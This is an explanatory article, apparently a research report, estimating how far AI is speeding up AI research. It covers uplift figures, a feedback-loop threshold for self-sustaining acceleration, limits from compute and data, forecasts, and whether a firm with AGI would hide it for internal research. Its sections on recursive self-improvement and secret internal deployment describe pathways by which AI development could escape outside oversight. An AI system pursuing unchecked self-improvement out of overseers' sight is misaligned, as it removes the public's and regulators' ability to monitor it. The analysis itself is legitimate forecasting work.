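If AI raises the output of labour 3.3 times and compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of 3.3^(1/3), or about 1.5, so the original eightfold speed-up adds only about 50% to research effort.

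The weight of one-third is only an illustration, but it matches an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. If a company divides its budget so that another dollar spent on people would achieve as much as another dollar spent on chips, each input's share of the budget equals its weight. Kwa uses a higher weight for labour, 0.55, suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With that weight, an uplift of 2.8 would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

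This helps to explain two statements from Anthropic that seem to conflict. Staff reported a fourfold uplift from Mythos Preview in March 2026, but the company wrote in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. If labour's weight is one-third, a fourfold uplift gives a 1.6-fold gain in research effort, which is consistent with the April statement. A weight of 0.55 gives a 2.1-fold gain, which is too high, so staff must have overestimated their uplift or labour must matter less than Greenblatt thinks. Anthropic hasn't published how it reached its April conclusion.

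### Has progress itself sped up?

The pace of AI progress is hard to measure in real time. METR (2026) points out that faster research becomes visible only once a finished model has the new capabilities, and that we would then have to separate AI's contribution from those of the company's researchers and extra computing power.

Models have been improving faster. According to Anthropic, the length of task they can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, down from seven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves, some of them steepening over time, predicted scores that weren't used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can speed up progress whether or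 not AI helped to develop it, so we can't infer from the acceleration how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Anthropic's own models raise a similar problem. METR has assessed their scores over time, including some from models that it identifies only by number. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. dprkay agrees with METR's argument that Mythos was not simply a one-off jump, but finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. A jump could come from Mythos being a larger kind of model than its predecessors, while a lasting change in slope would be expected if Anthropic's use of the model were speeding up its research. A forum user's redrawn graph is weak evidence for any particular number, and METR couldn't publish most of the underlying data. Still, the exercise shows how much the apparent acceleration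 depends on where someone draws the trend lines.

Growing computing power also increases research effort. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. With a weight of 0.45, that growth alone would multiply research effort by about 1.6 each year. A company's progress could therefore accelerate sharply with AI responsible for only part of the acceleration.

### When the gain would sustain itself

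So far, the gain from AI is a one-off multiple, in that a given model makes research somewhat faster. The gain compounds if the faster research produces a better model, which speeds up research again. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if this loop is strong enough to keep progress speeding up without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into three links. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. By 2026, the time needed to train a model as good as 2019's GPT-2 had fallen by a factor of 700. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, a more capable model adds to the company's research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms.

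For each link, they ask how large a percentage change comes out when 1% goes in. They then multiply the answers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. If a company has to double its research effort for each doubling of efficiency, the return is 1. If ideas become harder to find and it has to quadruple its effort, the return is 0.5. The other two terms are how much extra research a better model makes possible and how much better a model becomes when its algorithms improve.

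When the product is above 1, a small improvement in algorithms leads to a bigger one, and progress speeds up by itself. When it is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and progress would gradually slow if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

A product below 1 can still matter a great deal while those inputs keep growing. In the simplest version of the model, the feedback multiplies the long-run growth in algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1 − product), so a product of 0.5 would double it. The threshold at 1 separates progress that needs more people and chips from progress that can accelerate without them.

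### Working out the product

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. They assume algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. They set the return to research at 1 because research staff and chips have also grown about threefold a year.

To link algorithms to capability, they assume that improving algorithms by some factor raises the index as much as multiplying training compute by that factor. Across past models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points, so doubling it goes with about 4.5 points.

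The remaining link is the one they know least about, so they calculate how strong it would have to be:

1 × required response × 6.5 = 1, so required response = 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so moving from one to the other would need to have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

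They then make a rough estimate of the actual response. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. If uplift rose from 1 to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, it grew by about 9% per point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The product is then

1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

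where 0.087 is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by 16. This is a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach 1 over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to rise to almost 12.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Staff estimated it themselves, and it describes their output rather than total research effort, which also depends on compute. If we give labour the one-third weight from the earlier example, the product falls from 0.56 to about 0.19. The comparison also mixes models, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview while the 16 points extend to Opus 4.8.

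The return to research could push the answer the other way. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and one from Epoch AI's Anson Ho puts the gain at tenfold a year once post-training and everything else counts. If inputs still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 instead of 1:

| Yearly gain in algorithms | Return to research | Product if AI doubled research effort over 16 points | Product if AI quadrupled it |
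|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

One of these combinations passes the threshold, but it requires both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and a fourfold rise in total research effort, much more than the evidence on uplift supports. Still, the calibration alone is too rough to rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also rely on simplifications that might fail when they matter most. They combine people, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, so they can use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. They assume that progress and inputs have grown at steady rates, which would stop being true in an acceleration. They also treat the computing power spent on running AI researchers as a small part of past inputs, because companies publish almost nothing about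 it.

### Why the product is probably rising

An average over 16 points doesn't show whether the gain per point is rising or falling. Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more to researchers' productivity than it used to, because the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 added almost nothing, whereas the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added a lot. They also cite the rapidly growing share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to its coding agents, which suggests that OpenAI finds the agents increasingly worth the compute.

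Whether the threshold is met depends on the response at today's level of capability. If research effort doubled over four or five index points, the response would be about 15% per point and the product would be 1, even if the average response since early 2025 was much lower.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial that measures the benefit of extra capability, and METR's November pilot is close to one. On its single task, people worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.6. That would meet the threshold if the models were less than four points apart and all research sped up as much as this task did. Both conditions seem unlikely, because Fable 5 belongs to a newer and more capable class of model and the task suits AI unusually well. But if METR repeated the experiment with several models and more varied tasks, it could replace the weakest number in the calibration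 with a measurement.

Some evidence points the other way. METR tested how much agents gain from a larger budget when they try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Contributors' estimates imply that another 1% of speed costs about $2,500 of human labour. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but had nearly stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars per run. They seem to have exhausted the improvements they were capable of finding. A company in that position couldn't make steady progress just by adding inference compute. It would need a better model, or people, to find further improvements.

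AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already gets 50% of the performance that the hardware allows, AI research can at most double its speed. A company could see rapid progress while its agents used up such gains, then return to the old pace once only problems that AI couldn't solve were left. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and its early stages could look just like the start of self-sustaining acceleration.

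### Diminishing returns

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Economists have good reason to doubt this. In fields from agriculture to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because people make the easier discoveries first. Progress in algorithms has also taken ever more research effort. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether software progress could drive such an explosion. They are among those who estimate that better algorithms don't, on their own, make the next ones easy enough to find for that to happen.

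Unlike human researchers, AI researchers in effect multiply when algorithms improve. Once AI does all the research, an algorithm that halves the compute each AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many on the same chips. Progress accelerates if this larger workforce more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when the return to research is above 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

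This is compatible with a product of 0.56 today, because people still do the parts of the work that AI can't, so better models increase research output less than they otherwise would. The estimates for full automation leave out this effect. They also come from limited historical data, and a value just below 1 would reverse the conclusion. Diminishing returns are therefore less of an obstacle than the experience of other sciences suggests, but there is fairly little evidence that AI would overcome them.

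### Chips, scale and data

An automated workforce would still need chips for its experiments. More and better researchers can keep making progress with the same hardware if small trials reliably show what will work in a large model. But if each idea needs a trial near full scale, the number of chips limits how fast research can go, and a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

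Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, Chan and colleagues read the available data as suggesting that a software-only explosion is impossible.

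One reply is that researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI could improve those predictions. Another is that companies can use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. This feedback loop is real but slower, and it depends on power, factories and planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects after local opposition. The loop also doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that speeds up without more chips.

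Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that many algorithmic improvements only work well at large scale. They estimate that pre-training algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If a better algorithm needs a bigger training run to show its benefits, progress in algorithms can't replace growth in compute.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

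capability = min(algorithms, training compute) × training compute

Suppose training compute is 10 and algorithms are at 5, which multiplied together give a capability of 50. Improving the algorithms to 10 raises capability to 100, but improving them to 1,000 still leaves it at 100, because the company doesn't have the compute to use the better algorithms.

However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were trying to build large models. Companies have expected more chips every year, so they have had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed number. Academic researchers, who have much less compute, do look for such methods. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware might do the same, and make a kind of progress that isn't in the historical record. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since few people have tried to do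 this research.

Data could run short as well. Some apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, for example from filtering out bad text or paying experts to write good examples. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly solved this with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. This approach also suits AI research, since an agent can often test whether a change made a model better. It doesn't suit biology and other fields that depend on slow physical experiments, so a lack of data might hold back some capabilities much more than others.

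Finally, if each generation of model takes three months to train, a company can't produce ten generations in a year, however good its researchers are. It can keep improving an existing model through post-training, and better algorithms could shorten training runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go. They conclude that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting closer to it.

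### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely AI progress was to accelerate, with effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. They gave these estimates before most of the growth in coding agents, so they might well give higher numbers now.

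Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. This conflicts less with the METR pilot than it might seem to, because Clark was predicting an ability, and a system could have that ability while diminishing returns or a shortage of chips kept progress from tripling. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, report tentative extrapolations in which by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that last months. That is close to OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by March 2028, though all of these dates come at least partly from people who work at AI companies.

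## Would a company with an AGI use it mainly for AI research?

A company with an AGI could sell its services to law firms, hospitals and software companies, or use it to develop better AI. It would have strong reasons to do a lot of AI research, but customers would also be willing to pay far more than they pay for today's models, and both uses would need chips. The argument from ordinary behaviour works only if the company would favour research so heavily that outsiders would notice.

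### Good's machine

I. J. Good described how people would use such a machine some years before his 1965 argument, to which the idea is usually traced. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he imagined a machine that cost perhaps $100 million and was good enough to be "put to work designing an even better machine". An "explosion" would follow, and people would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good described the same sequence in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). People would teach the machine how it was built, ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and then let the machines tackle the hardest problems in science.

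*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. This argument is only about what the machine could do, not what its owner would choose to do with it. The earlier versions come closer to a claim about use, but in them the machine only starts with AI research, so that there will be better machines for everything else.

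Good also had in mind something more capable than AGI, which only has to match people. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that an ultraintelligent one would cost only twice as much. Bowden's objection is weaker today because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

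AI companies now make a version of Good's argument to investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public presents "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of its business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

### Reasons to keep it for research

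Cheap copies of an AGI would help most in fields where skilled labour is scarce, such as AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single frontier developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies employ thousands. Stix and colleagues expect that revenue from selling access to models "may quickly pale" beside what such a workforce could achieve inside the company.

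A company with an AGI could run a million copies as lawyers instead of AI researchers. The case for using it mainly for AI research depends partly on that research being unusually easy for an AI company to automate. The work is mostly digital and often has clear measures of success, and the company already has detailed records of how its own staff do it. The company also doesn't have to persuade an outside customer, such as a cautious hospital, to change its procedures.

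Research also pays off repeatedly. If a company spends $10 billion a year on running its models, an algorithm that makes them 10% cheaper to run frees $1 billion worth of chips every year. This is a good reason to do research while continuing to sell, because the improvement is worth more to a company with many customers. Only a gain in further research could make up for losing those customers, and whether that gain would be large enough depends on whether progress can accelerate by itself.

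The owner might also withhold its AGI to protect its lead over rivals, as Stix and colleagues argued, but it could have other reasons for secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company's leaders would hide an AGI for some months while it automated their research. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive job. He expects the leaders to fear a public backlash, faster-moving competitors and a government shutdown. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

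A company that wanted to hide an AGI would have a reason to use it internally, but it would also have a good reason to keep selling its products, because suddenly stopping would attract attention. This makes a company's ordinary behaviour weaker evidence that it has no AGI.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional company keeps its strongest agents for its own research and sells smaller versions to the public. Part of this has come true, in that AI now does a lot of the work at frontier companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". However, automating a good deal of their research hasn't stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from selling very capable models or publishing figures on how far the automation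 has gone. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo's prediction, which was about a company that already has an AGI.

### The case for selling it widely

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people overrate research as a use of AI. They cite the American economy, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research and development (R&D) contributed only about 0.2 percentage points of this, and private and publicly funded R&D together contributed about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

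Erdil and Barnett think that using AI for everything other than R&D would be worth more than using it for R&D. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. They estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more R&D. Even if they assume that R&D causes all the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, 1% more R&D has only half the effect of 1% more labour. They accept that an AI that automated all R&D and did nothing else would still be very valuable, adding at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

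They also point out that a company captures only part of the value of its discoveries, since competitors and customers benefit too. This weakens its incentive to use AI for research, even when that research would benefit society.

Their other main argument is that a complete researcher needs a wide range of abilities. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only 6 could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Others involved handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs, so they expect AI to automate much ordinary work before it fully automates research.

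The argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is meant to apply to AGI too. In a LessWrong discussion of it, one of its two writers said that AI would eventually match or surpass people at essentially everything, and that this didn't undermine their thesis.

The average return on research across the whole economy is a fairly weak guide to what an AI company would gain by using one more chip for research. Research on drugs, engines and crops may have a modest average return while research on algorithms has a very high one. An AI company can also keep a better algorithm secret for a while and use it on all its own chips, so it captures more of the benefit than the average inventor does. Medical scientists are also a poor guide to how easily AI can do AI researchers' jobs, because AI researchers rarely do physical work such as handling tissue samples. By 2026,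 AI was writing most of the code at AI companies, so parts of AI research were among the first skilled work it took over.

But people still make most of the important decisions in AI research. Erdil and Barnett's argument about breadth could therefore be right about the last part of the job to be automated, even if it is wrong about the first. If so, by the time an AI could replace a whole research team, it could also replace many other office workers, so its value to customers would rise at about the same time as its value in research.

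Erdil and Barnett also doubt that researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. They have no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow one for labour and capital in American manufacturing, where each is a rather poor substitute for the other. If research labour and experimental compute were equally poor substitutes and started with equal weight, then

research output = (0.5 × labour^(−0.43) + 0.5 × compute^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

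Output is 1 when labour and compute are both 1. If labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the labour term goes to zero and output approaches 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. An infinite number of AI researchers would therefore produce only about five times as much as the original team. AI research may well differ from manufacturing, but a company that found a similar pattern would soon look for other uses for its AGI.

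### Paying for the chips

An AGI could be very valuable without anyone being willing to pay for it in advance. Good saw this problem in 1965. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much. But he doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of Keynes's estimated value, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine was built.

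Today's companies have raised far more, but they have also committed to spending far more. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk" because its commitments are growing too. Even $441 billion is more than three times what the company had on hand. Anthropic doesn't have to pay everything at once, but it will need a lot of revenue or new investment to meet these commitments.

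Investors could decide to pay for research alone. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so a company can operate without selling anything in the meantime. But a company with costs as large as Anthropic's would have to persuade investors to replace its revenue, perhaps without telling most of them why.

However, a company doesn't have to sell its best model to earn money. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep a large model private and use it to train cheaper ones for sale, a process called distillation. The cheaper models would need less computing power to run, which would leave more chips free. They would earn less than an AGI could, but they might earn enough to fund the research.

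A company also learns from its customers, who bring problems that its staff would never have thought of and show where a model fails. Kokotajlo concedes that an AGI would be hard to hide if training it required learning from millions of customer interactions. The need to learn from customers is a stronger reason to sell a model for law or medicine than one for AI research, because an AI company's own staff can test a model on AI research every day. And if a weaker model attracts similar questions, the company can learn a lot from that model's users without giving them its best model.

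### The rival who buys the model

Parker Whitfill has pointed out that a company hoping to win through recursive self-improvement could lose its lead by selling access to its models. Suppose it uses each model to build the next, then sells access to the fourth. A rival could use the fourth model to build its own fifth without having paid to develop the first four.

The leader could forbid customers to use the model for this purpose, but it would have to detect those who did so anyway. OpenAI has already accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Raising the price wouldn't solve the problem either, since a rival AI company might be willing to pay more than anyone else.

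This is a good argument against releasing the best model, but it also makes withholding it less valuable. If the leader eventually has to sell the model, or if someone steals it, much of the lead disappears. An owner that expected to keep its advantage for only a few months would give up less revenue to get it.

Access to a model, however, gives the rival skilled labour but not the leader's chips, training data or unpublished methods. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in the earlier example, a rival whose labour becomes eight times as productive gets only twice as much research done. The leader can also sell a version that is poor at AI research, or limit access so that nobody can run thousands of copies.

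### Splitting the chips

Some of these considerations favor AI research and others favor serving customers, but a company can do some of each. Suppose each unit of its inference compute can either run AI researchers or serve customers. The company should keep moving units to the more valuable use until one more unit would be worth the same in either, or until one use has all of them.

The more compute the company devotes to either serving customers or AI research, the less it gains from adding more. It serves its best-paying customers first and has to cut prices to attract others. Additional copies of the AGI working on research have to share the same compute for experiments, so each one adds less than the one before.

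Before the AGI arrives, let the value of the next unit, in millions of dollars, be

research: 8 − 0.1 × units already used for research

customers: 10 − 0.1 × units already used for customers

With 40 units for research and 60 for customers, the next unit is worth 4 in either use, so the company has no reason to move any. An AGI would then change the numbers in one of several ways:

| | Value of next unit in research | Value of next unit for customers | Best split, research to customers |
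|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 8 − 0.1 × units | 10 − 0.1 × units | 40 to 60 |
| AGI triples both values | 24 − 0.3 × units | 30 − 0.3 × units | 40 to 60 |
| AGI raises research value fivefold | 40 − 0.5 × units | 30 − 0.3 × units | 50 to 50 |
| The same, but extra researchers stay useful | 40 − 0.05 × units | 30 − 0.3 × units | 100 to 0 |

If the AGI makes both research and customer work three times as valuable, the split doesn't change. Even when research gains considerably more than customer work, customers still get half the compute. The company uses all its compute for research only if the last unit is worth more there than the first unit sold to customers. In the bottom row, the last unit for research is worth about 35, while the best-paying customer would pay 30. The first AI researcher is worth the same as in the row above, but a shortage of experiments no longer makes later researchers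 nearly useless.

The need for revenue can change the answer. In the bottom row, the company earns nothing from customers. If it needed $540 million from them to pay its bills, it would have to keep 20 units for them, even though research would be a better use of those units.

Releasing the AGI might also have a large one-off cost, such as giving a rival the model. With the 50 to 50 split, research and customers are together worth $2,500 million. If the company released nothing, it would use only 80 units for research, because more AI researchers would add nothing, and it would get $1,600 million. Serving customers is therefore worth $900 million. If helping a rival would cost the company more than that, it should keep the AGI to itself, even though its last AI researcher would add almost nothing. It would do better still if it could sell a weaker model that didn't help the rival.

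### How much faster without customers?

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of compute for experiments, but a company could increase it by using chips that now serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides all its compute between research, safety work and customers. In the main scenario, half goes to research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The model assumes that the pace of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so halving research's share slows it by about 29%.

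The same formula shows what the company would gain by abandoning its customers. Research's share would rise from 50% to 95%, and

increase in pace = (0.95/0.50)^(1/2) = 1.38

Research would be 38% faster at first, and the company would finish in about 14.6 months instead of 18, but it would give up all its revenue. That might seem worthwhile if a rival were one month behind. Gan's scenario uses an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up, and with that lead, finishing three months earlier would matter much less. The shares and the square root are assumptions, so the exact figure isn't a forecast. But because most of the compute is already outside customer service, moving the rest can't speed up research much unless research responds to compute more strongly than Gan assumes.

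Pricing might still push the company somewhat towards research. Gan cites estimates that when the price of using language models falls by 1%, usage rises by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. If it rises by 1.1%, cutting prices brings in hardly any extra revenue. A company with the only AGI could then charge a few customers a very high price and use the remaining chips for research. But customers may respond more strongly over time, as they find new uses, and a company with close competitors can gain many more sales by cutting its price. The estimates therefore suggest that an AGI's owner might serve few customers, but not that it would serve none.

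Anthropic already uses most of its compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates from its filing that serving them accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest includes free users, research and other internal work, so we can't tell how much of the change went to research. But Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded what it can supply. It could presumably have sold more of that compute, so it seems to have valued the other uses at least as highly. Some of its chips may be better suited to training than to serving customers, though, which would make its compute less interchangeable than Anthropic's description suggests.

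### What the argument predicts

A company with an AGI would very likely use it heavily for AI research. The work is valuable, and the company understands it well and wouldn't have to find a buyer for it. The company could also use the AGI internally for other things. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* mentions strategic planning and the analysis of users' behaviour, both of which a company might prefer to do in private.

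Researchers are divided on whether companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep these models internal, and 20% expected a public release. Those who expected wider access mentioned commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, and the question was about which models customers would get rather than how many chips would be used to serve them.

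A company could keep its AGI entirely private and still spend a third of its compute on serving a weaker model. It would put essentially all its compute into research only if running more AI researchers and experiments stayed more valuable than serving even its best-paying customers, and if it had enough money from investors, a government or its own reserves to do without sales. Keeping the AGI private while selling a weaker model requires much less, because the company would only need to believe that releasing the AGI would hurt it more, by helping rivals or attracting unwanted attention, than the extra revenue would help.

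An AGI would most likely change how a company divides its compute between running models internally and serving customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes comparing the two amounts, since both would grow in a company that was simply getting bigger. An AGI would probably raise the ratio of internal to customer use, but the company could keep selling subscriptions.

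## Do the products a company sells and the people it hires show that it has no AGI?

Outsiders can see which products a company launches and which jobs it advertises, but not how it divides its chips between research and customers. People have treated these launches and job ads as evidence about whether a company has AGI, most often with OpenAI, which in 2025 seemed to be putting a lot of effort into work that had little to do with building AGI.

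### Videos, a browser and advertising

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making short AI-generated videos and scrolling through other people's. OpenAI wanted some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that goes to TikTok and its imitators, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). Soon after the launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport inferred in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that the company had realised its technology was impressive but not powerful enough to transform the world by itself. If OpenAI still believed that its technology would soon run large parts of the economy, he argued, it wouldn't be trying to "make a quick buck" from advertisements next to fake videos, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wouldn't be talking about letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica.

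Others made similar arguments. In *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*, the journalist Andrew Griffin (2025) complained that OpenAI and Meta, which had just launched a video app of its own, seemed to have put off curing diseases to make six-second clips. A post on Doug Belshaw's blog argued that if OpenAI were close to AGI, it wouldn't bother with Atlas, a web browser built on another company's technology.

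OpenAI has since dropped both products. In March 2026, it announced that it would discontinue Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* lists the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that let other developers use the model. In July, OpenAI announced that Atlas would close on 9 August. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes this as part of a wider cut in side projects. But OpenAI moved the browser's main features into its ChatGPT desktop app, so Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, sees a change of strategy rather than a retreat.

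OpenAI's advertising business, by contrast, has grown. Altman once called ads a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026), but OpenAI launched them in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) calls them one pillar of its business. By October, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries.

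Launching Sora seems to be weak evidence that OpenAI had no AGI, since the launch has an ordinary explanation. A popular app might have made money. If the launch did count as evidence, then closing Sora to free up chips should count as evidence that OpenAI had AGI. Few people would accept that, because the closure has an ordinary explanation too. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora used a lot of compute while OpenAI, under pressure from Anthropic and Google, was prioritizing capital, chips and business customers.

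### Paying for the research

Altman defended Sora by saying that OpenAI mostly needs capital to build AI that can do science. He wrote that "almost all of our research effort" was going into AGI, and that it was nice to make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". Some former employees quoted in *OpenAI staff grapples with the company's social media push* agree that the consumer business can, in theory, serve OpenAI's mission by funding research.

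Sora was not a convincing way to make money from users, but a popular product can help a company raise money from investors even while it loses money on every user. Soon after the launch, Altman admitted in *Sora update #1* that people were making far more videos than expected, often for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money" from them. He also said that turning a profit on Sora was "not in my top 10 concerns", according to *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the main lesson of Sora's launch was that OpenAI would need more compute, which is also what the company was telling potential funders of its data centres.

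The defence works better for advertising. In early December 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer said advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before them, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). OpenAI had committed to roughly $50 billion of compute in 2026, and a year of advertising at those rates would cover only 4% to 6% of that amount, before costs. The revenue is useful, but OpenAI still depends mainly on other revenue and on investors.

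A related defence is that products and research have separate teams. The people who build a video feed mostly aren't the people who would invent a better training method, so taking them off the feed might not speed up research. But the two groups compete for chips. Axios notes that all the frontier companies are short of computing power for both research and products, and OpenAI cited growing demand for compute when it closed Sora. Research and product work also overlap. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the Sora research team would carry on with world simulation, which the company hopes will help robots with physical tasks. Some work that looked like a distraction may therefore have been useful research.

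Sora may also have just been a mistake. "We'll make some dumb capital allocations," Altman told reporters (Fortune, 2025). An AGI ought to make such mistakes rarer, since its owner could ask it for advice. Altman said in an interview with the investment firm a16z that OpenAI has several times asked one of its models what the company should do and received an insightful answer that its leaders had missed. An expensive failure is therefore evidence that a company has no AGI, but only slight evidence, because leaders can ignore good advice.

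### Training for office work

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a more careful argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying a whole industry of suppliers to build practice tasks that teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He defined AGI as AI that could fully automate, say, 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

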